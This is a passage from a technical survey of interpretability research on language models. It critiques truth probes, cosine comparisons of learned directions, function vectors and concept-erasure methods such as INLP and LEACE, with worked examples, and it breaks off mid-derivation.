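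To measure how unusual a text was for the model, they used *perplexity*. For a text with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(u) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right),$$

where $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If a text has three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if the model had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time. Surprising text has a higher perplexity.

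All three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as typos, stray punctuation and reordering raised the statements' perplexity. It also fell on MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in the usual benchmark format, so the problem isn't limited to facts the model doesn't know.

### How steep is the fall?

Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the AUC and average perplexity of the different versions of each dataset, and reported its standardized slope. Such a slope normally gives the change in AUC, in standard deviations, when perplexity rises by one standard deviation:

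$$\beta = b\,\frac{s_{\text{perplexity}}}{s_{\text{AUC}}},$$

where $b$ is the ordinary slope and $s$ stands for the standard deviation. For Llama 3.1 8B on the simple statements, the paper's text gives −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one, while its tables have the two figures the other way round. The slope for P(True) was −0.64. On MMLU, the slope for the non-linear probe was −1.76.

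The last figure can't be a standardized slope in this sense. With a single predictor, $\beta$ equals the correlation between the two variables, which is never below −1. Haller and colleagues must have scaled at least one of the variables differently, and we can't convert their slopes into a loss of AUC without knowing how. The comparison between datasets is uncertain for the same reason, since a slope can be steep because the AUC fell a lot or because perplexity hardly varied.

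The table shows the non-linear probe's slopes for five of the models, with standard errors.

| Model | Simple statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 ± 0.20 | −1.20 ± 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

Haller and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across models and datasets, but the two Gemma models show no clear decline on MMLU. That doesn't prove they are robust, because a probe that starts near chance has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason. The largest model has the steepest slopes with this probe, but with P(True) on the simple statements, the 70B model's slope is flatter than the 8B model's (−0.37 compared with −0.64). A decline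 is therefore well supported for the Llama and OLMo models, but its size is not well established.

### Do the altered statements keep their meaning?

Haller and colleagues call their alterations "semantically-preserving", but one of them, negation, reverses the meaning by design. Negation had almost no effect on perplexity or on the AUC of the linear and non-linear probes. This is compatible with Levinstein and Herrmann's findings, because their probes had learned mostly from affirmative sentences. True and false negated statements can be separated, but a probe trained only on affirmative sentences may use the wrong direction to separate them.

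Typos can change whether a statement is true. The simple dataset includes "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", which becomes false if a single digit changes, though its label remains "true". Other typos may make a name unrecognizable, like the most heavily scrambled words in Wang and colleagues' experiments. If the model can't tell which city a statement is about, it can't judge the statement, even if its knowledge of cities is robust.

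Reordering a statement keeps its meaning but changes its last words, and the probes use only the last token's vector. Marks and Tegmark noticed that the largest differences between vectors at a statement's last word sometimes reflected which word it was, such as whether it was "China".

Another problem is that Haller and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on the original text and used it for every altered version. Models need several layers to rebuild words that have been split into unusual pieces, and Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in later layers for some tasks than for others. Some of the altered statements might have been easier to separate into true and false a few layers later.

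### Does perplexity measure unfamiliar wording?

Haller and colleagues interpret perplexity as a measure of how little a text resembles the model's training data. They checked this for OLMo, whose training data is public, by counting how often the six-token sequences in each version of the simple dataset occur in that data. These counts correlated with perplexity at −0.69. This supports their interpretation, but the correlation comes from only about a dozen versions of one dataset. Typos also make a text rarer and harder to read, so the correlation can't show whether rarity or reading difficulty lowers the AUC.

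Translation is the clearest exception. It changes nearly every word but didn't measurably raise perplexity, and it lowered the AUC more than its effect on perplexity would predict. Perplexity may be hard to compare between languages because it is an average over tokens. When the tokenizer splits a word into many pieces, the later pieces are often easy to predict from the first, which lowers perplexity. Translation errors could also account for some of the drop in AUC.

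Familiarity also doesn't easily explain the results for individual MMLU topics. US history questions had a low average perplexity of 6.3 but a steep slope of −1.80, whereas electrical engineering questions had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of only −0.20. Haller and colleagues conclude that more training data on a topic may not make its representation more robust. But the history questions were more than ten times as long, and the AUC for electrical engineering started at just 0.64.

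### How both results can hold

These results can be reconciled with Garg's finding that truth probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish translations while a text classifier did not. Garg changed the topic but kept the sentences short, clean and in English apart from the Spanish words. Haller and colleagues kept the facts the same but damaged or translated the sentences. A model can have a truth direction that works across topics and still fail to place a statement correctly along it when the statement is hard to read.

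Unlike Garg's comparison, Haller and colleagues' experiment has no text baseline, so it can't show how much of the probes' success comes from wording. They mixed all topics of the simple dataset and split the statements at random, so a probe could have learned word patterns shared by the training and test statements. Typos would disrupt those patterns too, so part of the fall in AUC could come from losing them rather than from losing information about truth. Training a text classifier on every altered version would show how large that part is.

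*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that directions for different types of truth overlap only partly and range from general to specific. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, and vice versa, but training on all types together produced a direction that worked for all of them. Azizian and colleagues (2025) found task-specific directions for the correctness of a model's answers, with probes for different tasks nearly perpendicular to each other.

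### The text around the statement

The surrounding text can change a truth direction even when the statement stays the same. Poulis and colleagues compared the bare statement "The city of Paris is in France." with the same statement between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple factual statements, the directions learned from the two formats were almost perpendicular. But directions learned from differently worded instructions were very similar to one another.

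Control experiments suggest that "Answer:" matters more than the question. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction was close to that for the bare statement. When they kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with "Green table running bright", the direction still changed, though less. One explanation is that the model computes its answer after "Answer:", so the probe learns a direction for that upcoming answer. Marks and Tegmark found that the vectors at the very end of their prompts already encoded the model's "TRUE" or "FALSE". The instructions also improved transfer from arithmetic to city statements in the Llama models, which would make sense if the upcoming answer has the same form in both tasks.

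Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. In the longer conversations, a probe that reads the last token depends on the model still carrying information about the earlier lie at that token.

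Format alone can matter about as much. On role-played falsehoods from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on bare statements had an AUC of only 0.63. Another probe, trained on the same statements as an assistant's replies in a chat and read from the token that ends the reply, reached 0.90. The chat-trained probe still failed when the true answer broke a formatting rule, with an AUC of 0.11, so matching the format did not remove the confound between truth and obedience.

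Earlier context can also change a probe's output. Poulis and colleagues cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who found that adding a premise before a statement changed how true a probe rated it. Von Klinski and colleagues cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that representations of truth changed greatly over a conversation. Such a change isn't necessarily an error. If the premise is that a story takes place on a flat earth, "The earth is round" is false in the story but true in the world, and a probe trained on isolated statements hasn't been trained to distinguish the two.

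## Can directions for different concepts be compared?

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions from two prompt formats were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity could be low because each direction also encodes its own format, so it doesn't by itself show that the model represents truth in two unrelated ways. Directions for unrelated concepts can also have a high cosine similarity because they share a format. Testing each direction on the other's data is more informative, though that test can mislead too.

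### How format changes the cosine

Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions of two unrelated concepts, and let $s$, $f$ and $g$ be surface features. All five are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose a researcher learns both concepts from one template, in which texts with the concept end in "Yes" and the others end in "No". Each learned direction then also contains the difference between the two answers, $s$:

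$$\cos(a+s,\; b+s) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

The concepts have nothing in common, but their directions look related.

Now suppose the researcher learns one concept twice, from two datasets in which it accompanies different and much larger surface features:

$$\cos(a+3f,\; a+3g) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.1.$$

Both directions contain all of $a$, and their cosine of 0.1 is well above chance, although most readers would call them nearly perpendicular. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

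Taking a difference in means removes the effect of wording that all the examples share. The effect remains when a method uses the vectors without this subtraction, as in the next experiment.

### One relation in three formats

When a prompt contains pairs such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", a language model usually gives the antonym of the next word. Earlier research found that a few attention heads are responsible for most of this behavior. The sum of their outputs is called a *function vector*, and adding it to the hidden states for another prompt can make the model perform the same task there.

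Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors depend on the format of the prompt. They used seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translations, past tenses and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. They ran 1,050 such prompts through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models.

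To select attention heads for function vectors, they mismatched the words in a prompt's examples (such as "house → cold"), inserted one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For what they call *concept vectors*, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, even when the prompts had different formats.

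In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors clustered by format. Those from the same format type had an average cosine of 0.90, even though they came from seven different relations. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, even when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter. Concept vectors clustered by relation, although those from the same format type still had an average cosine of 0.55. In all four models, the top five attention heads for function vectors did not overlap with the top five for concept vectors.

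The concept vectors cluster partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property. Steering is a more independent test. They wrote prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two translations into French, so that the model tended to translate the next word. They then added an antonym vector to push the model back toward antonyms. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability in one example, where the word was "salty".

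| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27, which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats, but over all the relations their gains were smaller than those of function vectors from a matching format. Concept vectors also did almost nothing when the prompt had no examples, so they seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests. They aren't tied to English words, since concept vectors from English examples raised the probability of the Spanish antonym in Spanish prompts.

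Opiełka and colleagues also argue that if function vectors contained a shared, linear representation of the relation, the cosine between vectors from different formats would reveal it. The example with $a+3f$ and $a+3g$ shows why this doesn't follow. Function vectors are sums of raw outputs, so they keep everything typical of the format, and this can hide a smaller shared part.

Another of their experiments suggests that such a part exists. When they moved head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into spoiled open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 points on average. In the opposite direction, the gain was only 2 points. A simple check would be to subtract each format's average vector, taken over all seven relations, and recompute the cosines.

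### Seven probes for correct answers

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each set, they trained a logistic regression on the vector at the end of the answer, mostly using the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

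Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. The highest value, above 0.7, was between the probes for TriviaQA and NQ, two sets of general questions, and those probes also worked well on each other's data. Probes for biology and arithmetic transferred poorly to other subjects. Across all pairs, the cosine correlated with transfer at 0.59, so it accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much AUC a probe lost on another task.

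"Orthogonal" is too strong for these results. The vectors have 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, and a value of 0.3 or 0.4 would be a substantial overlap. The correlation is also based on little independent data, because seven probes give only 21 different cosines. Still, it suggests that cosine is a rough guide to transfer when the probes share a model, layer and training method.

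### Can one representation give two different probes?

Two probes can use the same information even if their cosine is low. In Jiang's example of a model that stores a value twice, as $h = (y, y)$, one probe could have the weights $(1, 0)$ and another $(0, 1)$. Their cosine is 0, but they give every text the same score. Real probes often have more weights than training examples, so different weights can fit the same data equally well. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would show how low the cosine can get for this reason alone.

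Transfer tests can detect such duplicates, because the two probes would work equally well on each other's data. The probes in Azizian and colleagues' study mostly didn't do so, so duplicates can't be the whole explanation.

But transfer can also fail when the concept has exactly the same effect on the vectors in both tasks. A probe's weights depend on how everything else in the vectors varies. Suppose this other variation is Gaussian noise with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ in both classes. With unlimited data, logistic regression learns

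$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d,$$

where $d$ is the difference between the class averages. Take two tasks with $d = (1, 0)$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in both numbers. In task A, the noise in the two numbers has a correlation of 0.9, and in task B it has a correlation of −0.9. The weights are then proportional to $(1, -0.9)$ and $(1, 0.9)$, because each probe uses the second number to cancel noise in the first. Their cosine is 0.10. The table gives the AUC of each direction.

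| Direction | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on task A | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Probe trained on task B | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Difference in means, the same for both tasks | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Each probe fails on the other task because the noise is different, even though both tasks involve the same concept. Also comparing difference-in-means directions would help detect this, although those directions pick up their own confounds.

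Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero. These were as accurate as the ordinary probes. For most pairs of tasks, the dimensions the probes used overlapped by less than 15%, compared with more than 30% for the pairs that transferred well. But low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two probes rely on different information, because a sparse probe may keep either of two dimensions that carry nearly the same information. If $h = (y, y)$, for example, two probes for $y$ could have no overlap.

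Their tests with several tasks at once are better evidence. Probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task. Even the best weighted combination of the other six probes did worse than that probe. The probes therefore did not capture something specific to each task.

However, one probe trained on all seven tasks performed almost as well as the separate probes. So a single direction can work for all seven, although examples from six tasks aren't enough to find it. This direction could represent correctness in general, or it could combine seven task-specific cues.

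Adding the seven probes' weights worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. This fits the idea of a bundle of separate directions, but it doesn't distinguish that from a single shared direction, because adding seven identical probes would also give a working probe. Azizian and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the probes are nearly perpendicular, and argue that overlapping probes would interfere with one another.

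### Changing the angles without changing the model

Cosines also depend on the coordinates a network uses. Suppose one network has two difference vectors, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with a cosine of 0. Another network stores the second coordinate three times as large, and its next layer divides that coordinate by three before using it. Both networks give the same outputs, but the other network's difference vectors are $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$, with a cosine of −0.8.

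Probe weights change in the opposite way. Probes with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ would need weights of $(1, 1/3)$ and $(1, -1/3)$ to give the same scores in the second network. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the general rule. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes every vector $h$ to $Ah$, a difference vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe's weights $w$ become $A^{-\top}w$. Comparing a probe's weights with a difference in means therefore requires an *inner product*, which defines lengths and angles. Ordinary cosine similarity uses the inner product that counts all coordinates equally. The usual penalty on large weights uses it too, so rescaling the vectors can change which probe training finds.

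The problem is most serious for the queries and keys inside attention. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can transform the queries and undo the change in the keys, which can alter the angles between queries without affecting the model's output. This particular change doesn't affect the hidden states between layers, where most of the studies above measured cosines.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that a similar freedom exists at the output. The probability of the next word $y$ after text $x$ depends only on products between the final hidden state $\lambda(x)$ and a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word:

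$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right).$$

Replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ leaves every probability unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not favor one set of angles between directions over another.

Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product by its meaning. They want concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, to be perpendicular. Under some assumptions, one inner product with this property is

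$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v,$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance of the word vectors over the vocabulary. In effect, it rescales the space so that word vectors vary equally in every direction. The assumptions leave other choices open, and Park and colleagues picked the simplest. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also adopts this inner product.

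A test in Llama-2-7B covered 27 concepts, with a direction for each learned from word pairs such as "king" and "queen". Most of the directions were nearly perpendicular, but those for verb forms were related to each other, as were those for languages.

The near-zero values are weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same rescaling to random categories with members such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and these looked perpendicular too. Words for joy were also nearly perpendicular to sadness, although opposites should arguably have a negative cosine. Even random, untrained word vectors gave the same pattern.

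The groups of related directions are more informative, but shared words could explain part of the similarity within them. For example, "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepting" minus "accept" both subtract the vector for "accept". Even if all three word vectors were perpendicular to each other and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5, as in the example with $a+s$ and $b+s$.

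Steering experiments support the method better. Park and colleagues used the inner product to turn word-pair directions into vectors they could add to the final hidden state. Adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't affect the choice between "King" and "king". Their theory and tests cover only the last layer, so they don't show which angles to use in the layers where most probes work.

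### Large dimensions and frequent words

A few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. The vectors $(10, 1, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.99, but dropping the first coordinate from both lowers it to 0.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this pattern in four 768-dimensional models from 2018 and 2019: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. A large constant would only raise all the cosines together, so they also tested whether such dimensions affected which pairs of tokens counted as similar. After they removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained 4.6% of the variance in the old ones. After they removed three dimensions from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 23%.

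These dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Setting them to zero hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, so a cosine can depend mostly on dimensions that have little influence on the model's output. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each dimension to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect difference-in-means directions, because it cancels, but dividing by the standard deviation can change the angle between them a lot. Standardizing amounts to choosing an inner product, so a study should report whether its cosines keep the same pattern without it.

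Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) trained a cosine threshold on BERT's vectors to classify whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged the meaning to be the same in 54% of pairs, but the threshold classified only 25% as the same. Frequent words still had lower cosines after a regression controlled for their number of senses, their part of speech and whether the written form was the same in both sentences.

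One likely reason is that the vectors of a frequent word are more spread out. In a sample of nearly 40,000 words, the logarithm of a word's frequency correlated at 0.62 with the radius of the smallest ball containing ten of its vectors. This was measured on individual word vectors, but the spread could affect learned directions too. With equally small datasets, directions learned from more scattered vectors will be noisier and tend to have a lower cosine, even when the concept is the same.

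### Sentence vectors that look unrelated

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared different vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its token vectors and the vector of the marker at its start. They tested both kinds of vector from four models related to BERT on 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

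Electra's average vector and marker vector were almost perpendicular but performed similarly on tests of grammar and meaning, while RoBERTa's were close together but performed very differently. For example, on a test of whether a pronoun's gender matches its noun, Electra's average vector scored 0.93 and its marker vector 0.88, compared with 0.70 and 0.34 for RoBERTa's.

Two vectors could reach similar scores even if they encode the information differently, so Nastase and Merlo also tested transfer. They trained a small network to choose, from eight candidates, the sentence with the same sequence of phrases as the input. In Electra, a network trained on one kind of sentence vector also worked well on the other. The two kinds must therefore share a form of this information that the network can use, despite their low cosine similarity. The sentences had only 14 phrase patterns, so the result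 may not extend to more complex structures. The method also failed on another model, DeBERTa.

This is the pattern in the example with $a+3f$ and $a+3g$. The difference between a marker and ordinary tokens can be large enough to hide the grammatical information they share. RoBERTa's vectors show the opposite pattern. They look alike because they have a large part in common, although they differ in the smaller parts that a task needs.

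### Axes between opposite words

Some researchers compare many concepts by giving each one an axis between two opposites, such as "beautiful" and "ugly", and measuring where a word lies on each axis. Antonyms are difficult for contextual embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. "The house was beautiful" and "The house was ugly" differ in one word, so the vectors for the two adjectives share much of their information.

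Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, tried to make the two ends of each semantic axis more distinct. They hid each adjective in up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and asked BERT to predict it. They kept up to 100 of these sentences per adjective, choosing ones where BERT favoured the adjective's synonyms over its antonyms. They then computed the difference between the average vectors of the adjectives at the two ends.

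To test an axis, they left out one adjective at a time and checked whether it fell on the correct side of an axis built from the others. They called an axis consistent if the left-out adjectives from each end fell on the correct side on average.

| Vectors used | Consistent axes, out of 723 |
|---|---|
| GloVe, which has one fixed vector per word | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 393 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 436 |
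| BERT, random sentences, standardized | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardized | 512 |

Standardizing helped more than choosing better sentences, which fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding about large dimensions. Even with both changes, BERT was only slightly better than GloVe, and more than a quarter of the axes were still inconsistent. The test counts an axis as consistent at one end if all the sentences selected for that end came from a single adjective, which may slightly favour sentence selection.

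Even a consistent axis can be easy to misread. Health occupations scored high on "unhealthy", presumably because doctors work with illness rather than being ill themselves. The word itself can also mask the effect of its context. When Lucy and colleagues replaced every occupation with "person", similar ends of the axes scored highest whatever the occupation had been. Differences appeared only after they subtracted the usual score for "person" on each axis. A single cosine with an axis is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for the same word.

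### Do validity and plausibility share a direction?

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. Therefore some dogs are cats" is valid, given that canines exist, but its conclusion is implausible. People often confuse validity with plausibility, and language models make the same error.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested whether validity and plausibility have similar directions. They asked models to judge whether 1,280 arguments were valid and, separately, whether the conclusions were true. For each task, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the vectors just before the answer.

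In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.48 to 0.64. Directions for two control tasks, one on harmful requests and one on which of two words is more general, had cosines of only −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity direction, even though one of the controls used the same vocabulary as the arguments. The alignment therefore does not arise between just any two yes-or-no tasks.

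It could still come partly from the labels, because Bertolazzi and colleagues grouped the arguments by the model's own answers instead of the correct ones. The table shows how often two of the models called each kind of argument valid.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, answering directly | Qwen3-14B, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 95% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 61% | 93% |
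| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 33% | 1% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 2% | 0% |

If the four kinds of argument were equally common, 68% of the arguments that Qwen2.5-32B called valid would have a plausible conclusion, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. Because of this 35-point gap, the validity direction would contain about 0.35 of the plausibility difference. Even if the two concepts had perpendicular directions of equal length, the measured cosine would be $0.35/\sqrt{1+0.35^2} = 0.33$.

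This can't explain the whole alignment. When Qwen3-14B wrote out its reasoning first, plausible conclusions were almost equally common in both groups (51% and 49%), but the cosine was still at least 0.48.

The answer words are another possible cause, because "valid" and "true" are close in meaning and the vectors come from the position where the model is about to produce one of them. Both directions could share a component for this kind of answer, like the $s$ in $a+s$ and $b+s$. The control tasks don't rule this out, because their answers have other meanings. Steering with either direction worked only in late layers, which would also fit a direction for the upcoming answer.

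Bertolazzi and colleagues found that adding or subtracting the plausibility direction could reverse a model's judgments of validity, and that the validity direction could do the same to its judgments of plausibility. The two directions therefore share something that affects the output. But the shared part might represent only the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the model confuses validity with plausibility.

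Across models and prompts, they also found that a higher cosine went with a stronger influence of plausibility on judgments of validity ($\beta = 0.557$, $p = 0.017$). The labels complicate this result as well, because a model that is more influenced by plausibility will have more plausible arguments in its "valid" group, which by itself raises the cosine.

In a final experiment, they added the difference between the average vectors for the two tasks, multiplied by 1.5. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the average advantage when plausibility favored the right answer from 35 to 7 percentage points, with almost no change in overall accuracy. Adding the vector can therefore reduce the bias, but the vector also contains other differences between the tasks, such as reading a three-sentence argument rather than a single statement.

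Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models link the two concepts because most valid arguments in their training data also have true premises. If so, the alignment would be a property of the model rather than a measurement error. The evidence so far is stronger for a shared influence on the answer than for a shared concept. A stronger test would replace "valid" and "true" with arbitrary letters whose meanings change between prompts. It would also compute the validity direction from the correct labels, separately for plausible and implausible conclusions, so that the choice of examples could not introduce plausibility into the direction.

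## Can the unwanted information be removed?

Researchers can choose texts carefully to keep a surface feature out of a learned direction, erase the feature from the vectors afterwards, or train a model that stores it separately. These methods work best when the feature varies independently of the concept researchers want to capture. When the two are correlated in the data, erasure removes part of the concept or leaves part of the feature behind, and the usual check for success can miss both problems.

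### Choosing the texts

In the earlier example with requests and question marks, the punctuation component of the difference-in-means direction is proportional to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of texts in which the two features agree. This component is zero when the features agree half the time or when punctuation never varies. Several data designs are meant to meet one of these conditions.

| Design | What happens to the surface feature | What the design leaves in |
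|---|---|---|
| Paired examples | Both texts in a pair share it | Anything that changes along with the concept inside a pair |
| Crossed factors | It occurs equally often with and without the concept | Features that nobody thought to cross |
| Fixed templates | It is the same in every text | The words that fill the template's gap |

Devbunova, for example, used four sets of prompts to cover every combination of format and context, and Laicher and colleagues kept a word's spelling constant by replacing each occurrence with its dictionary form.

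Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, combined pairing with crossing for 1,036 concepts. Each concept is paired with an opposite, such as compassion with cruelty. A language model writes a setup, then two stories that start from it, one for each side. Crossing five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two story-writing models gives 1,000 stories per side. Scherbakov and colleagues then computed the difference in means between the two sides, leaving out the first 50 tokens of each story.

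Language and genre are the same on both sides, so they largely cancel. Directions learned from four of the languages still separated the stories in the fifth, with a median AUC of at least 0.997. Word counts from the other four languages would be of little use for Chinese, so the directions encode more than particular words.

The prompt around the story made little difference either. Across five formats, directions for the same concept had average cosines of roughly 0.92 to 0.97, whereas Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular truth directions. One likely reason is that Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over the story's own tokens instead of using the end of the prompt.

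The number of stories affected the angle between learned directions more than it affected their accuracy. With eight stories per side, the directions separated new stories with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two directions learned from different stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. Directions learned from two halves of the full set had a cosine above 0.99. A low cosine between two published directions may therefore just mean that the datasets were small.

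Pairing can't remove content that comes with the concept itself. A story about cruelty probably contains more pain than its partner about compassion, in every language. Many of the 1,036 pairs also contrast something good with something bad, so their directions may share a component for pleasant and unpleasant content. Comparing these directions with one learned from pleasant and unpleasant stories on unrelated themes would show how large this component is.

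Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, controlled wording more strictly. They learned a direction for each temperature from −20 to 110 °C using the same five sentences, such as "The display has settled at 20°C", and changed only the number. For 18 water words, such as "snow" and "boiling water", a language model wrote free descriptions of everyday scenes with no temperatures in figures.

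They then compared how the two sets are arranged. If the change from icy to boiling water resembles the change from cold to hot water, the change from 1 to 100 °C should also resemble the change from 8 to 55 °C. In Gemma-2-2B, the two patterns of similarity had a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the labels. Corresponding changes in the two sets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07.

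The templates don't remove the numerals, though, so a model that ordered numbers by size without treating them as temperatures might produce the same pattern. The correlation was already 0.56 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, which fits this explanation. Replacing the thermometer with a price tag would test it. The free descriptions have a different weakness, since the example for "snow" also mentions coats and the scent of winter, and its direction may therefore represent winter in general.

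### Erasing a feature from the vectors

Often the texts already exist and nobody can rebalance them. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), the method behind amnesic probing. Each round trains a new linear classifier to predict the unwanted property from the previous round's vectors, then projects every vector onto the classifier's *nullspace*, the set of directions that don't affect its output. For a property with two values, this means subtracting from each vector its projection onto the classifier's weight vector.

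Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors of words with male or female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network could still identify the association 85.0% of the time.

Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference between the class averages blocked linear classifiers about as well as repeated projections did, and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

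Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average vector. Equal averages are enough because replacing every vector with its class average never raises a linear classifier's average loss, and if the averages are equal, the classifier then receives the same input for every class.

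LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the vectors, measured by average squared distance. It first *whitens* the vectors, which means rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the part of each vector that lies along the differences between the class averages. Finally, it converts this part back to the original scale and subtracts it:

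$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here $W$ is the whitening matrix, $W^{+}$ reverses it, $P$ projects onto the differences between the whitened class averages, and $\mu$ is the average of all vectors. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing.

Erasing unwanted information can reduce accuracy on other tasks only slightly. Belrose and colleagues removed a person's gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, so that linear classifiers could no longer detect it. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

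### What erasure takes with it

If the two features in the earlier example, requests ($c$) and question marks ($s$), have the same size, an embedding is $(c, s)$, where each value is 1 or −1. Half of the texts are still requests, and $c$ and $s$ still agree in 80% of all texts.

The texts with a question mark have an average of $(0.6, 1)$ and the rest have an average of $(-0.6, -1)$, so the difference-in-means direction for punctuation is $(0.6, 1)$. Its squared length is 1.36. Projecting it out removes the following share of the concept axis's squared length:

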